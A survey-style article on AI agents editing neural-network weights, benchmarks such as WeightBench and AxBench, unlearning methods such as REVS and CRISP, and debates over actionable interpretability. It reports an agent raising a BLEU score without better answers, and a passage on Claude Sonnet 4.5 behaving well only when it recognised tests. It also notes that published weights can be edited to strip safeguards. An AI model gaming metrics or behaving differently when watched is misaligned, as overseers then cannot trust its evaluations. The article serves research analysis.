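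An edit that Astra made for mathematics also raised the smaller model's score on SciBench, a set of science problems, by 20.10 points. The edit it made for SciBench raised that score by only 17.11 points. This makes sense if both edits removed a general obstacle such as looping. The larger model had less room to improve, and no edit raised the larger model's score by more than 3.03 points on the edit's target benchmark.

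### A small model editing itself

A model with very little understanding can be used to test whether successful edits require it. In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-0.8B edit its own weights. The model sees a list of 318 weight arrays, chooses one or two, reads some of their values and statistics, and proposes a change, such as multiplying a block of numbers by a constant. A separate program applies the change to a copy of the model and tests it on two batches of practice questions. If the copy solves enough more questions than the current model, it replaces that model and proposes the next edit.

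The best of 24 runs on GSM8K raised accuracy from 11.8% to 61.0%, and further editing of another model brought its accuracy to 62.2%. The best result on MATH-500 was 32.2%, up from 7.0%. One model reached 24.2% by changing 16 numbers, which control how quickly one layer forgets earlier text. These are the best cases, and runs that the researchers had picked in advance gained less, an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500.

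The model showed little sign of understanding its edits. About 69% of its 11,580 proposals were invalid, mostly because they repeated an earlier edit or broke a rule in the prompt. Layer 0 received 62% of valid edits when the list of arrays followed the order of the layers, which put layer 0 first, but only 2.9% when the list was in random order. The model described the edit behind the 61.0% result as undoing an accidental multiplication by −1.9795, but the edit multiplied by that number instead of dividing by it. The model explained another edit with a sentence about the price of a chair, copied from a practice answer.

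Ling and colleagues then replaced the model with a program that proposed random edits.

| Source of the edits | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.8% | 7.0% |
| Best single random edit | 22.3% | 14.0% |
| Random search | 32.8% | 13.6%, with about 70% more attempts |
| Qwen editing itself, list in random order | 31.9% | 17.7% |
| Qwen editing itself, list in layer order | 61.0% | 24.7% |
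| Astra's simpler edit | 22.0% | 13.8% |
| Astra's loop repair | 66.9% | 49.5% |

When the list was in random order, random search matched self-editing on GSM8K. On MATH-500, random search found no improvement in the same number of attempts, so the model's proposals were better than random search there. Results were much better with the ordered list, but this doesn't show greater insight, because that list led the model to layer 0 by default, and a fair random comparison would favour layer 0 too.

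Astra's simpler edit, which set 256 columns of an attention output matrix to zero, did no better than the best single random edits in the table. Its loop repair did far better, and the random program could not have produced it, because the repair used a direction computed from activations. Astra's choice of that method therefore improved on blind search. But a gain alone is poor evidence of understanding, because Qwen had almost no understanding and still raised its own score fivefold.

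Random edits are also hard to beat in networks that detect objects in images. *Can Large Language Models Optimize Pretrained Neural Network Weights?* (2026) edited YOLO26 models and found no advantage for search guided by a language model over a random version of the same search at budgets of 8, 25 or 50.

### A higher score without better answers

An agent may also raise a score without improving what the score should measure. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov and colleagues asked an agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to improve a small mathematical model's solutions to differential equations. The agent's target was BLEU, which measures how closely an answer's text matches a reference answer.

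The agent changed at most 0.0084% of the weights and raised BLEU by 24% to 32% on one type of equation and by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5 on another. The researchers also checked the answers by substituting them into the equations, a test that accepts $y = x^2 + C$ for $y' = 2x$ however the model writes it, and found that the share of correct solutions had not changed. BLEU rose because the edited model used the references' notation, such as writing an exponent as `x^{2}`. An instruction in the prompt did not have the same effect, so the edit was useful for formatting, but someone who saw only the BLEU score would have concluded that the model had improved at mathematics.

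The agent's edits gave a real improvement on a second task, in which the model had to assign short comments to one of seven emotions. In three independent runs, the edits raised macro-F1 from 0.100 to between 0.396 and 0.451. Macro-F1 averages performance over the classes, and random guessing scores about 0.14. Koltcov and colleagues also fitted a classifier with a standard formula, which scored 0.424 when they wrote it into the weight rows the agent had chosen.

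So the agent had no special skill in setting the numbers, but it found a suitable place and form for the edit. Similarly, Barry's linear program matched Astra's edit for the loop repair while reusing Astra's layers. Koltcov and colleagues leave open whether a search without an AI agent would also have found the place.

### Writing examples into the weights

The best evidence for understanding comes from edits that researchers could interpret afterwards. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) gave four frontier models 16 examples of a simple task, such as turning a word into its opposite. The frontier models had to edit Qwen2.5-0.5B so that it did the task without examples in its prompt. They could run Qwen up to 50 times but could not compute gradients.

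When a prompt contains examples, they shift the residual stream at the last token in a direction that depends on the task and hardly at all on the particular question. Researchers call this shift a task vector:

$$t = h_{\text{with examples}} - h_{\text{without examples}} .$$

Adding the task vector $t$ to the residual stream reproduces much of the effect of the examples. Skianis and Likas did not tell the editors this, but in 89 of the 138 runs they annotated, the editor's main strategy was to put the task vector into the weights. The sparsest edits repurposed a few nearly inactive MLP neurons. The editor set each neuron's input weights so that the neuron responded to the prompt's format, and set its down-projection column to add the task vector.

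| Method | Accuracy over six tasks |
|---|---|
| No examples, no edit | 0.3% |
| 16 examples in the prompt | 89.3% |
| LoRA, trained on the 16 examples | 87.9% |
| Edits by Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5% |
| Edits by Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% |
| Edits by Gemini 4 Argon | 93.0% |
| Edits by GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% |
| A script that writes task vectors | 59.2% |

The editors' figures cover only the runs they finished. With unfinished runs included, Opus's score falls to 80.5%, below LoRA's. The editors also knew the tasks and wrote extra examples. When Skianis and Likas restricted them to the 16 examples, Astra scored 81.0% and Gemini 85.8%, while the gradient-based methods scored 86.5% to 88.2%. The script, which followed the editors' usual design, did about as well as the editors on opposites and capitals but failed at translation and arithmetic, where the editors had changed their approach to suit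 the task.

The design explains why the edits work poorly when a task is reworded. A neuron that responds to the format "Input: … Output:" should stay inactive when the same task is phrased as an ordinary question. With that wording, accuracy fell to 13% for Fable's edits, while the model with examples in its prompt kept 89%. Telling the editors about four wordings in advance raised their average accuracy over those wordings from 32% to 78%.

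Skianis and Likas also tested whether the interpretable part of each sparse edit was what made the edit work. When they applied that part alone, accuracy held up in 37 of 47 cases. In 28 of those 37, however, the interpretable part was the whole edit. That leaves only 19 informative cases, and accuracy held up in nine of them.

### WeightBench

Each of these studies tested one or two kinds of edit. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, set 42 tasks on networks with between 2,000 and 7 billion weights. They limited and recorded how often an agent could run a network, so that it could not succeed through unlimited trial and error. The score for each task is

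$$S = G\,e^{-2.23D}\,(1 - 0.1u)\,(1 - 0.1c) .$$

$G$ is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves, and $D$ is the loss on tests of other abilities. $u$ and $c$ are the shares of the allowed editing and computation that the agent used. An edit with $G = 0.8$, $D = 0.1$ and $u = c = 0.5$ scores $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.58$.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
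|---|---|---|---|
| Read what a network does | 10 | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Repair a network | 13 | 0.404 | 0.571, on nine tasks |
| Recognise impossible edits | 5 | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Write a network from zeros | 6 | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Compress a network without data | 8 | 0.207 | 0.220 |

Marasini and colleagues conclude that agents cannot yet patch language models. On four tasks involving reasoning loops, Opus scored above zero on three and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on one, while the two other models tested scored zero on all four. The researchers did not run GPT-6.1-sol on these tasks, and they did not test Astra at all.

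The agents also had less freedom than Astra had in the MIT experiment, and the reference solutions for half of the 42 tasks used help that the agents lacked, such as gradients. Runs flagged by the cheating detector scored zero until someone reviewed them, and nobody had yet. The scores are therefore lower bounds, and the conclusion about patching applies to these conditions. Skianis and Likas's editors successfully patched a language model, but for simpler tasks and with more chances to run the model.

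Recognising impossible edits tests understanding more directly. The agent should refuse requests that require knowledge the target model never had, but not those that only require removing an obstacle that hides an ability. All three Claude models scored between 0.485 and 0.500 on every task that tested this, about the same as random guessing. An agent that can't tell these cases apart has to attempt the edit to find out, as Astra did when it used up to 50 forward passes on Gemma without improving it.

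### The dispute over what the agents understand

Honnibal mainly objects that the MIT post combines two techniques and so suggests a deeper ability than either demonstrates. The only networks Astra worked on from raw numbers alone had at most 172,000 weights, and every experiment on a language model used Python. Honnibal accepts that the Qwen repair took skill and that models from a year or two earlier would have failed at all of these tasks, but says a human engineer could do the work.

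Goedecke agrees about the skill but doubts its importance. Goedecke compares a language model that edits weights to one that patches a compiled program. The patch may work, but programmers normally change the source code and compile it again. The equivalent for a neural network is to improve its training, and Goedecke expects AI models to speed up research mainly in this way.

In a post that Franzen quotes, Takehi hopes for something closer to debugging, in which models treat weights "like readable, editable code". Takehi and colleagues also predict that language models will soon optimise weights directly by reasoning about them. The logs they released are relevant to what Astra understood, but their reply about Qwen's thinking mode is not.

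In those logs and the later studies, agents clearly understand research methods. Astra and the editors in Skianis and Likas's study chose techniques that suited the problem, often from published work, and adapted them. There is much less evidence that agents understand particular weights well enough to predict what an edit will do. An agent that understands the methods but not the weights can replace some of an engineer's labour, but it needs to run the same experiments the engineer would.

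### Controls for a claim of understanding

A good edit has several possible explanations, and each calls for a different control.

| Other explanation | Control that tests it |
|---|---|
| Many changes would have worked | Random edits of the same size and shape, and edits optimised for other locations |
| Any search would have found the edit | A random or scripted search that tests the same number of valid edits |
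| The agent picked a lucky result | Several independent searches, and final test data that the agent never sees |
| The agent recognised a familiar network | Reordered labels or weights that leave the network's function unchanged |
| The score rose for the wrong reason | A separate check of the intended ability |
| The agent invented its explanation afterwards | Written predictions before each test |

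Random edits alone are too weak a control for testing whether an agent chose the right location. Wang and Veitch found that random attention heads looked like useless places to edit until the edits there were optimised. The same could be true of layers that an agent did not choose.

The scripted search needs as much information as the agent had. If it starts from the layers or direction the agent chose, it can show only that the remaining steps were routine. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) proposes a method that could serve as this search. It finds edits from the structure of the weights and contrasting activations, without using a language model. The study of object detectors also recommends that researchers count failed proposals and the computation the language model uses, and decide what size of improvement matters before they see the results.

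Some benchmarks already include several of these controls. WeightBench rotates and reorders the weights of its networks so that agents cannot rely on remembered positions. *IWIBench* (2026) has agents change the meaning of a word or update a fact in Gemma 3 4B, then applies the finished edit to a fresh copy of the model and tests that copy on inputs the agents have not seen.

Written predictions would test the agent's understanding most directly. Before running an edited model, the agent would state which behaviours will change, by roughly how much, and which similar behaviours will stay the same. For the loop repair, it might predict how much the same edit in layer 10 would reduce looping, or how much the edit would lower scores when the model is not looping. Researchers could then compare its errors with those of a simple rule, such as assuming that every layer has the same effect. If the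 agent predicted no better than the rule, researchers would learn nothing from its explanation beyond what the test results already showed.

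## Whether interpretability should be judged by what it lets people change

A search that tests enough changes can improve a model even when nobody understands the weights it edits. This makes it less clear what interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, adds to editing. Interpretability researchers also disagree about whether to judge their work by how well it explains models or by what the explanations allow people to do.

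Orgad and colleagues want the field to adopt the practical standard. They call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions with aims beyond interpretability. They define an action as a decision that people make because of the insight and would not have made otherwise. That last condition is hard to meet. For example, researchers used causal tracing to guide their choice of layer for ROME, but they could have found a good layer by trial and error.

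Actionability has two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely researchers specify the action, from a remark that a finding "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation is how well experiments show that the action is useful. Orgad and colleagues rate the account of MLPs as key-value memories low on both, because it included no recommended action, and rate the editing methods that grew out of it high on both. The editing methods' high rating depends on which tests are used, because the methods did much worse when researchers let the edited models answer freely.

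### Barriers and a checklist

Orgad and colleagues blame the field's limited practical effect partly on incentives. Researchers can publish a new method without showing a use for it, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability at the machine learning conference ICML, 21.8% of submitted papers were judged insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. An earlier study they cite found that other researchers use interpretability papers mostly for ideas, and rarely credit them with a change to training, model design or evaluation.

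Orgad and colleagues also point to weak experiments. Many studies use small models and examine only a single next token, whereas people use models to write long answers. Many compare a new method only with other interpretability methods, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve". Engineers outside the field also need specialised software and detailed knowledge of model internals to use the results.

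Under their checklist, researchers should name a problem and the people who could act on it, propose a specific action, carry it out, and test it on realistic models and data. The result should beat standard methods such as prompting and fine-tuning, generalize to other settings, and leave unrelated abilities intact. Explanations should also be useful to the people who receive them. The repair of Qwen's reasoning loops shows why the comparison with simpler methods matters, since turning off the model's thinking mode raised its mathematics score about as much as the repair did.

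Orgad and colleagues count surgical edits to weights among the field's most actionable results, although they call them "not yet fully practical". They also argue that a successful application is evidence that an insight reflects how the model really works. This is the weakest part of their case, because a useful edit can rest on a wrong explanation. Wang and Veitch, for example, changed a model's truthfulness equally well by editing randomly chosen attention heads. Orgad and colleagues partly address this problem with two of their more detailed criteria, under which researchers should check whether the component they name explains the behaviour better than alternatives do, and whether interventions on it have the effects they predicted.

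### Steering compared with prompting and training

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made the comparison with simpler methods on a large scale in *AxBench*. They tried to make Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in answers to unrelated instructions. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each model. They trained most methods on 144 short texts per concept, half of which contained it.

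Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}.$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three ratings makes the overall score zero, so a model that mentions the bridge but ignores the instruction scores zero. The researchers also tested how well some methods could detect a concept in a text. Guessing scores about 0.5 on this test, and a perfect method scores 1.

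| Method | What it does | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds an instruction to include the concept | 0.929, by asking another model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a low-rank change to activations | Not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all weights (smaller model only) | Not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains a low-rank change to weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
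| ReFT-r1 | Trains one vector to detect and add the concept | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | Adds the gap between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Adds the vector of a matching feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | Adds the direction that a trained classifier uses | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting scored highest, and its lead was bigger in the larger model. ReFT-r1 came close in one layer of the smaller model, scoring 0.633 to prompting's 0.698. In one layer of the larger model, it scored 0.630 to prompting's 1.075.

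The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for making the model produce it. A direction that detects a concept well can therefore be a poor one for steering the model. Hase and colleagues similarly found that tracing where a model stores a fact was a poor guide to where to edit it.

The test suits prompting well, because each of its concepts fits in a short instruction and Gemma's developers trained the model to follow instructions. The ranking also depends partly on which methods count as interpretability. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, while Orgad and colleagues list its family of methods among the successes inspired by interpretability. The interpretability methods in the table all change activations, so the benchmark does not test localised edits to weights. The nearest equivalent for edits that insert facts is the comparison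 by Ren and colleagues, in which adding the fact to the prompt beat every weight editor.

### Better labels for features

The sparse autoencoders may have done badly partly because of their feature labels. Wu and colleagues took the labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue in which language models describe each feature, and warned that such labels often describe single tokens and miss more abstract ideas.

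In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features with the tags people attached to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and checked how well that share predicted a tag such as "baseball". They kept up to 50 of the best matches per site. On several of the 11 sites, steering Gemma-2-9B with these features worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

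The comparison with LoRA favors the features, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, while the features were scored on new ones. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which suggests that the new concepts were easier. The procedure also keeps only features that match a tag well. The results therefore show that some features steer effectively, but an engineer may find no good feature for the concept they need.

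Jørgensen and Hansen also found more direct support for interpretability. Removing a filter that kept only features that seemed likely to affect the output made little difference, so features chosen only for what activates them usually produced the matching topic too. They think steering is mainly valuable in research, where it can test whether a feature's label is right. They are less hopeful about using it in products, and describe it as a form of "controlled damage" to the model.

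### Changing a trait without locating it

The method in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* needs no claim about where a trait is, because it uses the difference between two oppositely trained copies of a model. For sycophancy, the researchers get the training data by recording the model's answers to simple questions, first with an instruction to flatter users and then with the opposite instruction. They remove the instructions from the records and use LoRA to train one copy on each set of answers. If $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$ are the weights of the two copies, the edited model has weights

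$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + k\,(\theta_+ - \theta_-),$$

where $k$ sets the strength and a negative $k$ reduces the trait.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two copies learned in common. Suppose one weight rises by 0.03 in both copies because both learn to write short answers, while another weight rises by 0.02 in the flattering copy and falls by 0.02 in the other copy. The difference is zero for the first weight and 0.04 for the second, so the edit changes only the second.

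The researchers compared weight arithmetic with adding a steering vector to activations. On sycophancy questions unlike those used in training, the steering vector was weak. Weight arithmetic did better, especially at changing the content of answers and not just their tone. It also did better on a math task in which the user always suggested the right answer during training and a wrong one during testing.

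In a further experiment, they trained a model never to refuse ordinary mathematics questions and then tried to make it refuse harmful requests worded like such questions. Weight arithmetic worked, while a steering vector computed from the same examples of refusal did not. But the simplest method, mixing those examples into the mathematics training, was again competitive and generalised surprisingly well.

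The evidence on side effects is thin, since the researchers checked for them only with narrow multiple-choice tests. In the main experiments, they also compared their method with only one kind of activation steering. A reader informally tried the method on a small model, aiming to reduce how much the model's moral judgements favoured authority. The edit scored 19.0 on the reader's measure of targeted change, against 17.4 for a carefully written prompt, but eight methods that change activations scored higher. The figures for the other methods came from a separate run.

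The difference $\theta_+ - \theta_-$ can also help monitor training. Some narrow training sets make a model behave badly in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers computed a direction for "evil" behaviour and measured how closely the weight changes from other training runs aligned with it. With a few exceptions, this identified the runs that had used such training sets, without any example of the model behaving badly. They concede that a developer can do little with one possibly unreliable number.

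### Removing private information

Prompting is a much weaker alternative to editing weights when the aim is to remove information, because anyone who downloads a model can leave out the prompt. Belinkov's talk *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability* presents two removal methods, both of which Belinkov helped develop, as examples of what interpretability is good for.

*REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) describes a method for editing a model so that it stops reciting private details. For an email address, for example, the method targets the two rarest tokens, since nobody can recover the address without them. It selects layers whose output ranks a target token highly. In each layer, it takes the most active neurons and edits, one by one, those whose down-projection columns most favour the token.

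Let $n$ be such a column and $U$ the matrix that scores output words, so that $Un$ lists how much the column favours each word. REVS lowers the target's entry from $s$ to a smaller number $l$, then converts the list back into a column with the pseudoinverse $U^{\dagger}$, a substitute for the inverse of a matrix that is not square. Since $U^{\dagger}U$ is the identity,

$$n' = U^{\dagger}\big(Un + (l - s)\,e\big) = n + (l - s)\,U^{\dagger}e ,$$

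where $e$ has a one at the target token and zeros elsewhere. The edit therefore adds a multiple of one fixed vector to each chosen column. Of all possible vectors, $U^{\dagger}e$ comes closest to changing the score of the target alone. For a single token, the change to the matrix is again a rank-one edit.

The researchers tested REVS on Llama-3-8B, which had memorised 205 email addresses and 203 web addresses from its training data. They also trained it to memorise invented social security numbers. Their removal score is a target token's position in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, capped at 100. Each item has two target tokens, and the one further down the ranking sets the item's score. Specificity is the share of other memorised items of the same kind that the model can still recite.

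| Information | Removal, REVS | Specificity, REVS | Removal, constrained fine-tuning | Specificity, constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social security numbers | 98.9 | 82.2% | 63.9 | 24.3% |
| Email addresses | 59.7 | 65.7% | 53.0 | 49.3% |
| Web addresses | 78.2 | 30.9% | 59.1 | 18.6% |

REVS beat constrained fine-tuning on both measures for all three kinds of information. Choosing neurons by both activity and word preference worked better than choosing them at random or by gradients, so location mattered for this edit. REVS also resisted attempts to extract the removed tokens from the model's internal states better than the other methods did, except on email addresses, where it was a close second.

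The results are mixed on the checklist's requirement that an edit leave other things intact. The model's scores on general knowledge hardly changed. But after the researchers removed 50 web addresses, the model could recite less than a third of the others. Removing the social security numbers also lowered its score on grade-school mathematics from 47.8% to 44.2%, perhaps because the removed tokens were digits.

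### Removing hazardous knowledge

The second method removes knowledge of a subject instead of particular strings. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to find features that activate more often and more strongly on hazardous texts than on harmless texts about the same field. It then trains a LoRA update that lowers those features' activations on the hazardous texts. Two further terms in the training objective keep the model's activations on the harmless texts close to their original values and preserve its fluency.

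CRISP locates the knowledge in features of the activations, and training then determines which weights change. It does not attribute the knowledge to a particular matrix. The table shows results for biology in Llama-3.1-8B. RMU, an established unlearning method, trains the model to move its activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction.

| Model | Hazardous biology questions | Ordinary biology questions | General knowledge | Fluency on related topics (0 to 2) |
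|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| After CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |
| After RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |

Guessing on the hazardous questions would score 25%, so CRISP removed most of the model's advantage over chance. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary biology less than RMU did. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, CRISP lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 55.3% to 29.7% and on ordinary biology by less than one point. These are among the best results for a method guided by interpretability, and they come from a comparison with methods that do not use features.

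The edit still reduced fluency on related topics by 38% in Llama. A low score on multiple-choice questions also doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. The CRISP researchers say that traces may remain in the model, and they leave open how well the edit resists deliberate extraction. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, answers that an edit had apparently removed often came back after further training.

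The chosen features also show a risk in relying on labels. One selected feature in Gemma had a catalogue label about flowers, but it also responded to texts about how viruses replicate. An engineer who chose features by their labels would have missed this feature.

Both methods worked on models with at most 8 billion weights. Belinkov acknowledges that interpretability has so far dealt with simple tasks and small models and takes a lot of work, but hopes that automation and AI agents will help it scale.

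### An audit of a commercial model

A case from 2025 comes closer to practical use, although it changed activations rather than weights. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

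The steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them. The researchers also understood little of what was happening inside the model. The result depends on the steering removing the model's awareness of the test without itself causing bad behaviour. The Google DeepMind post describes this as a core difficulty in such experiments.

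Anthropic used the steering to test the model, not to repair a released product. The steering still meets the definition of actionable interpretability, because it gave developers information that their ordinary tests had missed. None of the removal experiments reached that stage.

### Whether partial understanding is enough

The Google DeepMind team uses the Sonnet audit to justify a change in its research. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely but was disappointed with the progress. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and tries the simplest methods first. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the change, Nanda (2025) argues for grounding research in tasks with objective results.

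The team's main evidence for working this way is its experience with sparse autoencoders. In 2024 it spent much of its time making them reproduce activations more accurately with fewer active features, without knowing how much accuracy any application needed. It learned more from practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The features were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

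Orgad and colleagues also call for practical tests, but they count more outcomes as useful than the Google DeepMind team does, whose priority is the safety of AGI. Besides safety, they include better performance, better decisions by a model's users, and new knowledge that people gain from a model. Some safety researchers object to including performance because methods that make models more capable may also make them more dangerous.

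*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends trying to understand networks fully, partly on the grounds that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. In weight editing, knowing the mechanism could also help researchers spot side effects that nobody has thought to test for.

### Research without a planned use

David Bau, who helped develop ROME, replied to the Google DeepMind post in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), which recounts the history of Venetian glassmaking. He argues for research driven by curiosity because nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes the stronger claim that the most important breakthroughs almost never had a plan for their use, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their discoveries would change the world.

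Exploratory work in interpretability has also proved useful later. Geva and colleagues did not propose any edits when they described MLPs as memories, and the work on attention heads that copy earlier text influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. These examples don't show how often this happens, because people remember the ideas that turned out to be useful.

Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory research is necessary and do not ask every paper to have an immediate use, but they want researchers to keep track of what their findings make possible. The Google DeepMind team is stricter and suggests exploring for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, then finding a task that can test the result. The task can be about understanding, such as predicting what an intervention will do. For weight editing, this removes much of the conflict between scientific and practical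 aims, since a correct prediction about an edit's side effects would serve both.

### Models too complex to explain

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers), doubt that the mechanisms exist in a form people could understand. They compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can use might take up a paragraph. If an explanation that short were adequate, they argue, engineers could probably replace the model with a far simpler one. A summary would also leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

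They support this with earlier studies from the field. In one, a neuron in BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers used a different dataset. In another, researchers spent months finding the components that a model with 70 billion weights used for one task, but those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

The argument is strongest against trying to explain a model completely. Editing a model requires only a reliable account of one behaviour and of what else the edit will affect. REVS and CRISP achieved useful results without explaining the rest of the model. But the point about rare cases applies to edits too, because an edit that passes every ordinary test may still fail on unusual inputs.

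Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which involves studying patterns of activity across many neurons and using them to control the model. The evidence so far doesn't show that this gives better control. Linear artificial tomography, an early representation engineering technique, scored 0.127 for steering in AxBench, while sparse autoencoders scored 0.165. RMU also changes whole patterns of activity, and did worse than CRISP on hazardous biology.

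Orgad and colleagues reply that it is too early to give up, since large language models have existed in their current form for only about five years. They also argue that some faults, such as invented facts, persist as models grow, and that ordinary tests detect these faults without explaining them. But they accept that many lines of research still lack decisive evidence that interpretability beats the alternatives with little extra effort.

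### Access to the weights

Most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's weights and activations, which the developers of the leading commercial models do not give to outsiders. Orgad and colleagues point out that concern about these same models is one of the main reasons for the research. The developers can still use the methods, as the Sonnet audit shows, so the lack of access matters most for regulators and independent auditors. Even with open weights, Orgad and colleagues consider it largely unsolved how an auditor could credibly show that a model contains no dangerous mechanism.

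When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can edit them. Edits can remove the model's safeguards, so publication helps people who want to misuse the model as well as those who want to repair it.
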